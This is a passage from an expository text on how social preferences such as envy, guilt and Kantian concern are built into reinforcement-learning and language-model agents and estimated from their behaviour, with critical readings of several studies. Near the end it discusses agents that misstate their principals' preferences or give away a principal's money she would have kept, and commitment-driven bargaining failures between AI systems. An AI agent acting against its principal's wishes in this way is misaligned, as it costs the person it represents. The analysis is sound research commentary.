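The estimates from human opponents are still a reasonable starting point. In both 2023 experiments, people were more likely to accept larger offers, and this relationship was about equally strong for human and AI proposers. An agent could start with these estimates, allow for a wide range of values around them, especially lower values of β, and narrow the range as people respond to its offers.

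## Social terms in the reward of a learning agent

The agent that played Colored Trails tried to maximise its own score, and used a model of people's social preferences only to predict which exchanges they would accept. A designer can also give an agent a social preference of its own. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. If the designer adds a social term, the reward also depends on what the other agents receive.

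### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added the envy and guilt terms of the Fehr-Schmidt function to the rewards of agents that learn by playing simple video games. Laboratory games usually pay everyone at the same time, but agents in a video game collect their rewards at different moments. Suppose two agents take turns eating apples, one per step, and each apple is worth 1. Comparing their latest rewards would show a gap of 1 at every step, just as if one agent ate every apple.

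Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards count for less:

eᵢ(t) = d × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, and d, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old total that carries over to the next step. The agent learns from its reward at step t minus the envy and guilt penalties, which now depend on the gaps between the running totals.

If d is 0.9, the gap between the two totals settles at about 0.53 when the agents take turns, but at 10 when one of them eats everything.

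Smoothing also changes what α and β mean. If an agent that is ahead of all the others eats one more apple, it adds 1 to its lead now, 0.9 at the next step, 0.81 at the one after, and 10 in total. With β = 0.05, its guilt penalty for that apple totals 0.5, so a β of 0.05 here works roughly like a β of 0.5 in a game with a single payoff. Likewise, an α of 5 works roughly like an α of 50. Hughes and colleagues tried many combinations and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, whereas the mean estimate of α in laboratory games is about 0.47.

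### Cleanup and Harvest

In both main games, five agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. They can also fine one another, which reduces the reward of the agent that imposes the fine by 1 and the reward of its target by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent removes waste from the water supply, which is some distance from the orchard. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better by staying among the apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once agents strip it bare. The group does best if everyone holds back, but each agent gains at first by eating quickly. Agents without a social term did badly in both games.

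The guilt term worked best in Cleanup. An agent receives a penalty when it eats apples while the others have none, and cleaning is the quickest way to reduce the penalty because it produces apples for the others. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned a lot and the group's total reward was high. However, most of the group had to have the term for it to work, because agents with it were easy to exploit.

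The envy term worked best in Harvest, where it led agents to fine those that overharvested. One agent with the term was enough to keep the apples growing. But each fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide, and the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, although Fehr and Schmidt had argued that it can sustain contributions to a common fund when players can punish each other. Hughes and colleagues explain that fines discourage free riding but don't directly encourage cleaning.

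The benefit of both terms depended on timing. Learning programs have difficulty linking an apple eaten now to a shortage hundreds of steps later, whereas the social term penalises greed almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social term, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the term helped partly by giving the program earlier feedback during training. People may cooperate in such situations for a different reason, since they can often foresee the shortage.

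Hughes and colleagues also built small versions of the dictator game, in which two agents were in separate rooms and could press a button to move or remove apples. Agents with the guilt term gave away apples even when this could only reduce their own supply, and agents with the envy term removed apples from a richer agent. Both results match the direction of human behaviour, but they don't show that the agents gave or destroyed as much as people would.

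### Later versions

A running total of past rewards can make an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, although it may soon have plenty to eat. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses future rewards instead, and also replaces the envy and guilt terms with the constant-elasticity function.

Pairs of agents were trained in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean failed. With the new function, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequality aversion, and the pair earned more than twice as much. Greater altruism, meaning more weight on the other agent's reward, increased the amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for equality spread the work more evenly. When the agents put almost all the weight on each other's reward,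 equality fell sharply. The new function also did better in Harvest, but that comparison used only one random seed.

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' smoothed rewards, but an agent can't see how rewarding an outcome is for a person. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it observed and did, then apply the same prediction to the other agents. In Cleanup, inequality-averse agents that relied on these predictions produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, the true rewards led to the highest total. Because each agent estimates what it would have earned in another's place, the method is accurate when all the agents value the same things, but it could be seriously wrong about a person with different tastes.

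Equal totals can also be a poor standard when players start from unequal positions, just as equal shares were for many of the students who had invested different amounts. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tries to correct inequality aversion and social value orientation for such games.

### Which agents people preferred

These experiments measured how well agents did with each other. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play a game called Coins with trained agents. Two players of different colours collect coins of both colours. In the first of three studies, a player earned 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost 2 points. The other two studies added 2 to every payoff so that nobody lost points.

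McKee and colleagues trained the agents with a social value orientation, here a target for how rewards should be divided. The target was 0° for selfish agents and 45°, meaning equal rewards, for prosocial ones. Each kind had a steady version and a clumsy one, in which the program replaced half of the agent's chosen moves. The prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone, while the selfish ones took all the coins.

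In the first two studies, about 100 people each played 12 one-minute rounds, rated how warm and competent each agent seemed, and said which agents they preferred. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the one that was worse at collecting coins.

People tended to prefer agents with which they scored higher, but their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than their scores did. In the first study, the ratings explained about 44% of the variation in preferences and the scores about 36%. People preferred agents they saw as warmer, and had a slight preference for agents they saw as less competent.

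The third study measured a decision instead of an opinion. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Ratings again predicted the choice better than scores did. Each extra point of warmth, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again, while competence made no clear difference. Because people rated the agent before choosing, some of the warmth ratings may have reflected how much they liked the agent.

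Some participants also wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from the prosocial agents. This is in some tension with the evidence that people feel less guilt towards machines, though they could feel less and still feel some. The study is good evidence that a social term can make an agent more welcome, but not that people themselves divide rewards at 45°.

### Training a language model on a utility function

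A language model can learn a social preference from written examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on a small set of new examples. They made one selfish agent and one Kantian agent. The Kantian agent used Alger and Weibull's utility function, with equal weight on the actual and the hypothetical payoff (κ = 0.5). Describing these preferences in the prompt without fine-tuning had not produced consistent behaviour.

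Each agent learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Lu and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, assumed that the other player would cooperate as often as people had in an earlier experiment, and calculated the best strategy under each utility function. The training examples contained the reasoning as well as the answer.

In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. The assumed first mover cooperates 33% of the time. The assumed second mover cooperates 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection. A selfish agent moving first therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second and the first mover has cooperated, it defects, because 90 is more than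 81.

Under the Kantian utility function, the second mover instead does better by returning cooperation. If both players cooperated first and returned cooperation, each would get 81. If they cooperated first but exploited cooperation, each would get 90 or 34 depending on their role, or 62 on average. When the actual payoffs are also included, returning cooperation is worth about 65 and exploiting it about 57.

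Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on new prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the untuned model returned cooperation almost every time, the Kantian agent did so 89% of the time and the selfish agent never did, so the training clearly changed the model's behaviour.

But the agents didn't follow their utility functions reliably. In one prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent's stated beliefs implied that it would get about 50 from defecting first and 28 from cooperating, yet it cooperated in every session. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperating first was the right answer in too many training examples. Training on one game also didn't teach the model to apply its utility function in another. In an ultimatum game where accepting was worth 15 and refusing 10, the selfish agent always refused and the Kantian agent accepted only 2% of the time,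 although neither utility function gives a reason to refuse.

The table compares the parameters that Lu and colleagues used to generate the examples with those they estimated from the trained agents' choices. The human estimates come from Van Leeuwen and Alger's earlier experiment.

| | α (envy) | β (guilt) | κ (Kantian weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish training examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agent after training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
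| Kantian training examples | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kantian agent after training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Human participants | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The selfish agent's β and κ are close to the human estimates, but it never returned cooperation, while people did so 31% of the time. Similar values for a few parameters are therefore weak evidence that an agent behaves like a person.

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the untuned agents averaged 1.84, the selfish agents 1.73 and the Kantian agents 1.64. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the Kantian agents averaged 1.44, slightly below the competitive price. Lower prices are good for customers, and Lu and colleagues consider them consistent with Kantian preferences. But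 a seller who asks what she would earn if the other seller charged the same price should favour the monopoly price. With κ = 0.5, the formula implies prices above the competitive level unless "everyone" includes the customers. The utility function doesn't explain the low prices, which come from only three runs per condition.

The agents' answers about self-driving cars raise a similar doubt, because the selfish agent's answers do not consistently look like concern for its own side. It rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 out of 100 when a family member would be riding with it, and at 87.5 when a coworker would be, which does look like such concern. But it rated its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at zero in the family case, even though it would be a passenger too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's earlier training probably still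 influenced the agents' answers, and that their agents and test settings were highly simplified.

### A useful reward and a model of human values

None of these designers set the social preferences from data about people, apart from the beliefs that Lu and colleagues borrowed. Hughes and colleagues and Wei and colleagues searched for the parameters that produced the best results. McKee and colleagues chose two contrasting targets, and Lu and colleagues set κ at 0.5, five times the human estimate. These are sensible ways to build a cooperative agent, but if a designer keeps the parameters that lead to cooperation, that cooperation can't show that the function describes human values.

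The chosen parameters can be very different from people's. Wei and colleagues' best agents put a weight of 0.7 on the other agent's reward and 0.3 on their own. The strongly altruistic students in Zurich put only about 0.61 on the other person's payoff, even when they were ahead and that person had been kind to them. The best value of r, the function's equality parameter, also changed from 0.2 in Cleanup to 0.6 in Harvest, as expected of a setting tuned to each game.

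Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to set the size of a guilt term from human data instead. They used an existing data set in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and reported how happy they felt. They estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered people's happiness when those people had made the choice themselves. They got a weight of 1.118 and used it to penalise an agent when its gamble turned out badly for its partner. The agent chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for people and 39.8% for an agent with a weight of 1.

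This is the right kind of question, but the evidence is very weak. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the data are compatible with weights from about −13 to 16. The weight is also measured in points of happiness per bad outcome, but the agent's penalty multiplies it by an amount of money, and nothing makes the two scales match. Each version of the agent was trained only once. An agent that flipped a coin would have chosen the safe option 50% of the time, which is closer to the human figure than the calibrated agent's rate.

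In a proper test, the researcher would first have people play Cleanup or a similar game, estimate α and β from some of their sessions, and fix the values before training any agents. She would then train agents several times and compare them with people in sessions not used for the estimates, including some with changed rules, such as a more expensive fine. The comparison should cover who cleans, who fines whom and how much individuals differ, because different behaviour can produce the same number of apples. It should also include alternative reward functions, such as altruism, and selfish agents that make mistakes.

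A poor match could still result from the learning program rather than the utility function, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with other learning methods. She would also have to count more cooperation than people show as a failure. If people left the river dirty half the time and the agents always cleaned it, the function would describe people poorly, even though the agents might be better partners.

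## Language models in place of fitted functions

A designer could also predict people's responses without fitting α and β. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including arguments about prices, favours and fair shares, so an agent could describe a deal to one in words and ask how a person would respond. The designer would not have to decide in advance whether envy, intentions or entitlements matter. How well a model predicts people's choices is separate from how it behaves when it handles money for someone, so a model that would keep every dollar for itself might still predict generous people's choices accurately.

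### Simulating people

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) treat a language model as a stand-in for a person. Researchers can give the model money, information and preferences. The first draft, from 2023, used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. In the 2026 version, they repeat six of Charness and Rabin's two-person choices with four later models, including GPT-4o.

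With no further instructions, the models chose quite differently from the original participants, although their training data almost certainly included the published results. One model tended to choose selfishly, and the other three tended to pick the larger total payoff. Horton and colleagues then gave the models personas that cared only about fairness, only about the total or only about their own payoff. The models nearly always chose accordingly.

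Horton and colleagues next looked for the mixture of personas that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. For the other three models, it left out the fairness persona.

The mixtures were tested on Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, where one player either settles the allocation or lets the other choose. The mean squared error in the share of people choosing an option was 0.182 without personas and 0.094 with the mixtures. This is a clear improvement, but the square root of 0.094 is about 0.31, so a typical prediction was still off by about 31 percentage points. In the six original tasks, always guessing 50% would have given a mean squared error of 0.074. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it suggests that the mixtures were far too inaccurate to use for setting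 offers.

In larger-scale work, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on human choices, and Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) reported that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. But a bargaining agent also needs an estimate of how widely people's choices vary.

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, tried to capture that variation. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a list of trait scores such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5", called a type vector, and asked it to play as someone with those traits. They compared its choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in games that included the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games. The people played mostly in classrooms and often without pay.

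Without a type vector, GPT-4.1 usually gave the same one or two answers, while people's choices varied widely. Mixtures of type vectors with three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) largely reproduced the human distributions in most games. But Jackson and colleagues fitted the mixture for each game to people's choices in that same game, so this result doesn't show that the method can predict choices in a new game.

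They tested prediction on 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. For each person, they left out one game, found the vector that best matched the person's other choices and used it to predict the choice in the omitted game. The table shows the average errors relative to those of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that game.

| Prediction | Error relative to machine learning |
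|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 1.00 |
| Best type vectors | 1.11 |
| Another person's choice, drawn at random | 1.43 |
| A uniformly random guess | 1.73 |

This is the strongest of these results because the type vectors came close to a model that had much more information. The figure of 1.11 is somewhat optimistic, though, since it uses whichever number of traits worked best in each game. The vectors slightly outperformed machine learning only in a solo game about risk and in a game of competing producers that just 31 people had played. In the other roles, including all roles in the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, they did no better than machine learning, with error up to 24% larger.

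For 448 of the 1,734 people, even the best-fitting vector missed their choices by an average of more than 10% of the possible range.

The trait scores don't measure motives. The best set of three traits left out both altruism and fairness. Even an irrelevant trait, such as how much milk the player takes in coffee, improved the match to individuals, because changing its score changed GPT-4.1's answers. An agent might predict someone well with scores that include "Altruism: 2 out of 5", but it shouldn't conclude that she cares little about others.

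### Failures of simulated groups

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had copies of the same model play each other and compared the results with human averages. The twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the largest models may do better. A model counted as matching a human average if its results were reliably within a margin set in advance, such as five percentage points for ultimatum offers. For the prisoner's dilemma, its results had to fall within the human range.

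| Behaviour | Human benchmark | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a common fund, round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Contribution to a common fund, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |

Contributions fell over time in only one of the 11 models and rose in seven. A simple rule that bases each player's contribution on what others contribute did much better, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%. Letting players punish each other lowered final contributions in four of nine models, whereas in most human experiments it raises them. A designer who used these models to decide whether a group needs a punishment system could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

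The models also reacted to details that shouldn't matter. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

An agent's offers can vary widely depending on which language model it uses. One model accepted every ultimatum offer Bin Tareaf tested, down to 10 points out of 100, while two others rejected almost every offer. An agent that used the first model to choose its offers would offer 10%. In the population of the 1999 calibration, only the 30% of people with an α of 0 would accept, so the agent would earn 27% of the money on average. Offering one third would earn it 60%.

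Personas can make a language model's responses more varied without making its portrayal of groups realistic. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that language models misportray social groups and flatten the differences within them. Flattening those differences would repeat the error of fitting one average person.

Horton and colleagues respond to such failures by calibrating the simulation on human choices. This helped in their own test, but it requires some of the data that simulation was supposed to replace, and it carries over any bias in the human sample, such as a reliance on students.

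### How models themselves treat others

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to language models from 2023 and 2024. Six of nine models passed a test of calculating both players' payoffs in the ultimatum game, and then played both roles in 56 settings, 100 times each. Their envy parameter (α) was mostly lower than people's, meaning they accepted offers that people tend to refuse. One exception refused every offer, which made its α extremely large. Ross and colleagues write in their text that guilt generally followed human behaviour, but in their chart's caption that it was higher.

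Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. They estimated an α of 0.45 and a β of 0.54, and considered the α low compared with human values of 0.6 to 1. But the α is close to the mean of 0.467 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, so only the β looks unusual.

The estimate of α is also hard to reconcile with Gemma-7B's behavior. An α of 0.45 implies refusing anything below 24% of the money, yet Corazzini and colleagues report that the model accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 requires an α of at most 0.125. The estimate of 0.45 probably comes from games with less money, where offers had to be whole units. When the total is 3, for example, the smallest positive offer is a third of the money. The estimate of β is doubtful too, because it comes from ultimatum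 offers, which may reflect fear of refusal instead of guilt.

A language model can resemble people in one game and behave very differently from them in another. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave away 46.4% in the dictator game and sent 16.4% in the trust game. People in the six national samples gave 43% and sent 60%.

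### Stated choices and actual play

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests whether language models show the same preferences in simple choice tasks and in repeated games. It uses three recent open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). The choice tasks include the equality equivalence test and Bruhin and colleagues' dictator games. In the repeated games, players contribute to a common fund, try to prevent a shared loss or manage a resource that could run out.

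Up to a constant scale, their utility function is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

Here X is the model's total payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights on money, equality and the environment are m, q and v, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. Leaving the environment aside, this is the Fehr-Schmidt function with

α = q/m − a and β = q/m + a.

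Because a can't be negative, α can never exceed β. Abels and colleagues' function therefore can't represent a player with more envy than guilt, the pattern Fehr and Schmidt considered normal.

Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with an error model. In the repeated games, the error model starts from the logit rule and also allows a model to choose at random, repeat its last action, look only one round ahead or care less about later rounds. Without these allowances, a model that contributed little because it planned badly could look selfish. Estimating the weights and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming nearly perfect decisions.

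In the choice tasks, all three models divided the money weight about equally between themselves and the other person, and q was close to zero. This corresponds to an α of about −0.5 and a β of about 0.5, so the models favored the largest total, whoever received it. In the repeated games, a and q were both close to zero, which makes α and β about zero. The models also put less weight on the environment in these games.

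Suppose a token contributed to a common fund returns 0.4 to the model and gives its partner 0.8. Contributing costs the model a net 0.6, so if a is the weight it places on its partner's payoff, it contributes when 0.8a is greater than 0.6(1 − a), or when a is above 0.43. Estimates from the choice tasks predict that the model will contribute, while estimates from the repeated games predict that it will keep the token.

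Bad planning alone can't explain this gap, because it remained in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. Mistaken beliefs about the partner probably didn't cause it either, since the instructions stated the rule the partner followed. The models may have recognised the choice tasks as tests of generosity and treated the games as contests, but the experiment doesn't show this.

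Nunnari and Pozzi found that human estimates shift in the same directions, with a higher α and a lower β in strategic games. But β fell more for these models than for people.

The results also partly answer whether newer models differ from those that Ross and colleagues studied. The three newer models showed little sign of envy in either setting. Their guilt was above the human average in the choice tasks but close to zero in the games. Three models are too few to establish a general trend.

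Users can try to set an agent's preferences by describing them in its instructions. Abels and colleagues tested this with 24 personas and found that the models followed broad priorities but reproduced finer distinctions less clearly. When the instructions called for an a of 0 or 1, the average estimates in the games were 0.05 and 0.93. Instructions meant to produce a money weight of one third led to an average of 0.47, and those meant to produce one half led to 0.48. When told to care only about the environment, the models gave it a weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.42 in the game about managing a resource.

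Parameters fitted to a model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another about as well as assuming it followed its instructions perfectly, and often better. A designer who wants to know how generously an agent will negotiate should therefore watch it negotiate instead of relying on a questionnaire or its instructions. However, the partners in these games followed fixed rules, so the estimates may not apply to people who adapt.

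### Choosing between them

None of these studies compares a language model with a fitted utility function on the same people's choices in new games. The table therefore compares how the two methods work, not how accurate they are.

| | Fitted function | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Choices from people like the counterpart | None to get an answer, but human choices to calibrate and check it |
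| Transparency | A few parameters with stated meanings | An explanation in words, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Coverage of context | Only the features for which it has a term | Anything the designer can describe, but also irrelevant details |
| Detecting error | Some choices contradict the function | Almost any answer can seem plausible |

A function's parameters make its predictions easy to inspect. If β is 0.4, a person who is ahead will pay up to 67 cents to raise the other person's payoff by $1. Researchers can learn something similar about a language model, but it takes much more work. Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B when they told it to be generous and when they told it to be selfish. Shifting the activity in one direction raised the average amount sent in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and shifting it in the opposite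 direction cut the amount to 2.8%. Answers to three unrelated number puzzles barely changed. These experiments show which internal features affect giving, but don't provide a formula for how much the model will give at each price.

A language model can take account of context, such as an apology, a promise or the reason for a price rise, whereas a fitted function needs a new term for each. But the language model may not respond to these details as people would, and it may also respond to irrelevant ones, as did the model whose cooperation changed with the order of the options.

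Errors are easier to find in a function than in a language model. A person who refuses 40% of the money can't have an α of 0.5 unless she made a mistake. A designer can catch a language model's errors by changing the payoffs so that a familiar answer no longer makes sense. Bin Tareaf paid ultimatum responders 40 points for refusing, so a model trying to earn the most would refuse any lower offer. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason step by step put its cut-off in the right place. Another refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf thinks it had memorised the human tendency to refuse offers of less than about a third.

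A designer could combine the two methods by having a language model rate how appropriate each action would seem in a particular situation. The designer would then put the ratings into Krupka and Weber's function and estimate the weight on them from people's choices. The designer would need to check the ratings against people's own, but mistakes in them would be easier to find than mistakes in a single prediction of what someone will do. For a long series of similar offers, a fitted distribution of α is probably the better choice, because the agent can correct it by counting refusals.

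## Which social preferences an agent should serve

Fitted functions and language models can both help an agent predict what a person will choose. The fifth premise is that an agent acting for that person should also pursue whatever utility her choices imply. Under that premise, an agent acting for the responder who refused $2 out of $10 would cancel her $2 refund to stop a stranger from getting $8.

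### Leaving out envy and spite

John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, argued in 1977 that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count when society adds up its members' interests. He reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person is no reason to help her hurt another. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, excluding these preferences means setting the envy parameter, α, to zero, and doing the same with the guilt parameter, β, if it is negative. The agent would then let both refunds go through.

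The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), separating personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. He objected to counting external preferences, whether kind or hostile, in utilitarian arguments for public policy. His view would exclude both α and β. In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), Robert Goodin compared filtering the preferences that enter a collective decision with limiting which decisions are allowed, as rights do, and defended filtering.

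One reply, based on autonomy, is that an agent that ignores a responder's α replaces her judgement with its designer's. A responder who turns down $2 is giving up her own money, and she may think standing up to a bad offer is worth $2. Harsanyi and Dworkin were also writing about collective decisions, whereas an agent with one principal is more like that person's lawyer. The reply is weaker when other people lose out, as the proposer does when he loses $8. But a designer can limit what the agent may do to others without changing its model of what its principal wants.

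Another reply is that refusals help uphold fair dealing. In the 1999 calibration, a selfish proposer offers everyone one third, including the 30% who would accept anything, because he can't tell who they are. If designers removed envy from every responder's agent, and proposers knew it, a selfish proposer would offer nothing, and even responders who never felt envy would lose the third they get now.

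This is a good argument for refusing low offers, but an agent doesn't need envy to refuse them. Its principal could tell it to reject any offer below 30% from a proposer who could have offered more, and otherwise to judge outcomes by the money she receives. The agent would then refuse $2 out of $10 in the game and leave the refunds alone.

### Counting some people twice

Dworkin objected to external preferences partly because counting them gives some people extra weight. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If the town counts the wishes of people who don't swim but admire those who do, each swimmer benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her own.

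Suppose an agent divides money among Ann, Ben and Carla by maximising the sum of their utilities. Ann and Ben care only about their own money. Carla's utility is her own money plus 50 cents for every dollar Ann gets. The sum is

π(Ann) + π(Ben) + [π(Carla) + 0.5π(Ann)] = 1.5π(Ann) + π(Ben) + π(Carla).

The agent would give Ann $10 rather than give Ben $14. Ann has an admirer, so her $10 counts as 1.5 × 10 = 15, while Ben has none, so his $14 counts as only 14.

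Maximising the sum of people's utilities can also disadvantage altruists. When they were ahead, the strongly altruistic students in Zurich weighted their own payoff at 0.537 and the other person's at 0.463. If the other person is selfish, the two utilities add up to 0.537 times the student's payoff plus 1.463 times the other's. An agent that maximised this sum would take a dollar from the student whenever that gave the other person more than 37 cents. The student would give up the dollar only if the other person got at least $1.16.

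The 37-cent figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the student's utility is divided by 0.537, so that her own dollar counts as 1, it describes her choices equally well, but the figure rises to 54 cents. The agent can't determine from choices alone which scale to use when it adds one person's utility to another's.

Envy makes adding up utilities work even worse. If a woman with an α of 4 has less than a selfish man, their utilities add up to five times her payoff minus three times his. An agent maximising that sum would destroy his money even if she got none of it, and the same is true whenever her α is above 1.

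An agent that serves several people can avoid these problems by counting only what each person receives. This leaves out real benefits, such as a parent's pleasure in her child's good fortune. But Carla can still act on her sympathy for Ann by giving Ann some of her own share, which takes nothing from Ben. An agent that serves only one person has no utilities to add up, so if that person wants to give $20 to charity, the agent can send the money.

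### Sending an envious agent

A responder who bargains through an agent can choose its α. A selfish proposer who knows which agent he faces offers nothing to one with an α of 0 and 44% to one with an α of 4. A responder who wants only money therefore gains $44 out of $100 by sending an agent with an α of 4, even though she feels no envy herself. Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling argued in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956) that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to concede, for example by sending an agent with instructions the agent can't change.

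This works only if the other side knows the agent's α. If the proposer can't tell agents apart and offers everyone one third, an agent with an α of 4 refuses and its principal gets nothing, while an agent with an α of 0 accepts and its principal gets $33. Overstating envy earns the principal more if the proposer can inspect the agent's instructions or has seen it refuse before. Clifton expects advanced AI systems to change both how credibly agents can commit and how well they can model one another.

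If everyone openly overstated their envy, the result would not be so bad. Suppose 100 responders, with a dollar at stake in each deal, all send agents with an α of 4. The proposer offers 44% and every deal goes through, so he earns $56 instead of the $60 he earned by offering a third, and the responders get $44 in total instead of $30. But the agents' refusals would no longer be evidence of what their principals want.

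An agent can also be more generous than its principal without anyone intending it. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* reports a β of 0.67 for GPT-4o, against a human benchmark of 0.24, while the α values were close (0.18 and 0.16). Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, if a principal with the human β let an agent with GPT-4o's β divide her $100 in a dictator game, it would give away $50 she would have kept.

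### Demands that add up to more than the total

Inequality aversion alone never makes anyone hold out for more than half. Two agents with an α of 4 need at least 44% each, which leaves 11% to bargain over, so they can always agree if both know how much there is to divide.

An agent may not know the other side's limit. Suppose a buyer values a used car at $1,000 and the dealer would lose money selling it for less than $900. The buyer's agent believes the dealer's limit is $700, so it thinks there is $300 to share. With an α of 4, it insists on 44% of that, or $133, and will pay at most $867. The deal fails, even though both sides would have gained at any price between $900 and $1,000. The dealer could reveal his true limit, but the agent has little reason to believe him because dealers have an incentive to exaggerate. Clifton's agenda lists private information, together with incentives to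 misrepresent it, among the standard explanations for why rational parties go to war.

Fairness ideals can prevent agreement even when both sides have all the facts. Suppose one party thinks she is due 60% of the gains and the other thinks he is due 55%. No division satisfies both. Whether they still make a deal depends on how much each minds getting less than their due. If m is the share a person thinks she is due and s is the share she gets, a version of the envy term measured from m gives

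U = s − 2α × max(m − s, 0).

The factor of 2 makes this identical to the Fehr-Schmidt function when m is half and s is at most half. She accepts when s is at least 2αm/(1 + 2α).

| α of both parties | Least she accepts (ideal of 60%) | Least he accepts (ideal of 55%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 36.7% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 48.9% | 102.2% |

At low values of α, both parties feel short-changed but still make a deal. If each has an α above 3.3, no division is acceptable to both. Only 10% of people in the 1999 calibration have an α that high, so two such people would rarely meet by chance.

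However, principals can exaggerate what they are due as well as how much they mind getting less. If a principal with an α of 1 claims to be due 80%, her agent rejects anything below 53%, compared with 33% if she claims half. She gains if the other side believes her and has made a modest claim. If both sides claim 80%, there is no deal. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises this concern about powerful AI systems, because their ability to make credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

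Making each agent more faithful to its principal doesn't help, because the principals disagree. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) argues more generally that aligning each system does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between systems. The worked example supports this but doesn't show how often such failures would happen. People may settle for less than they said they would when they see that a deal is about to fail, but an agent that follows a fitted function will not.

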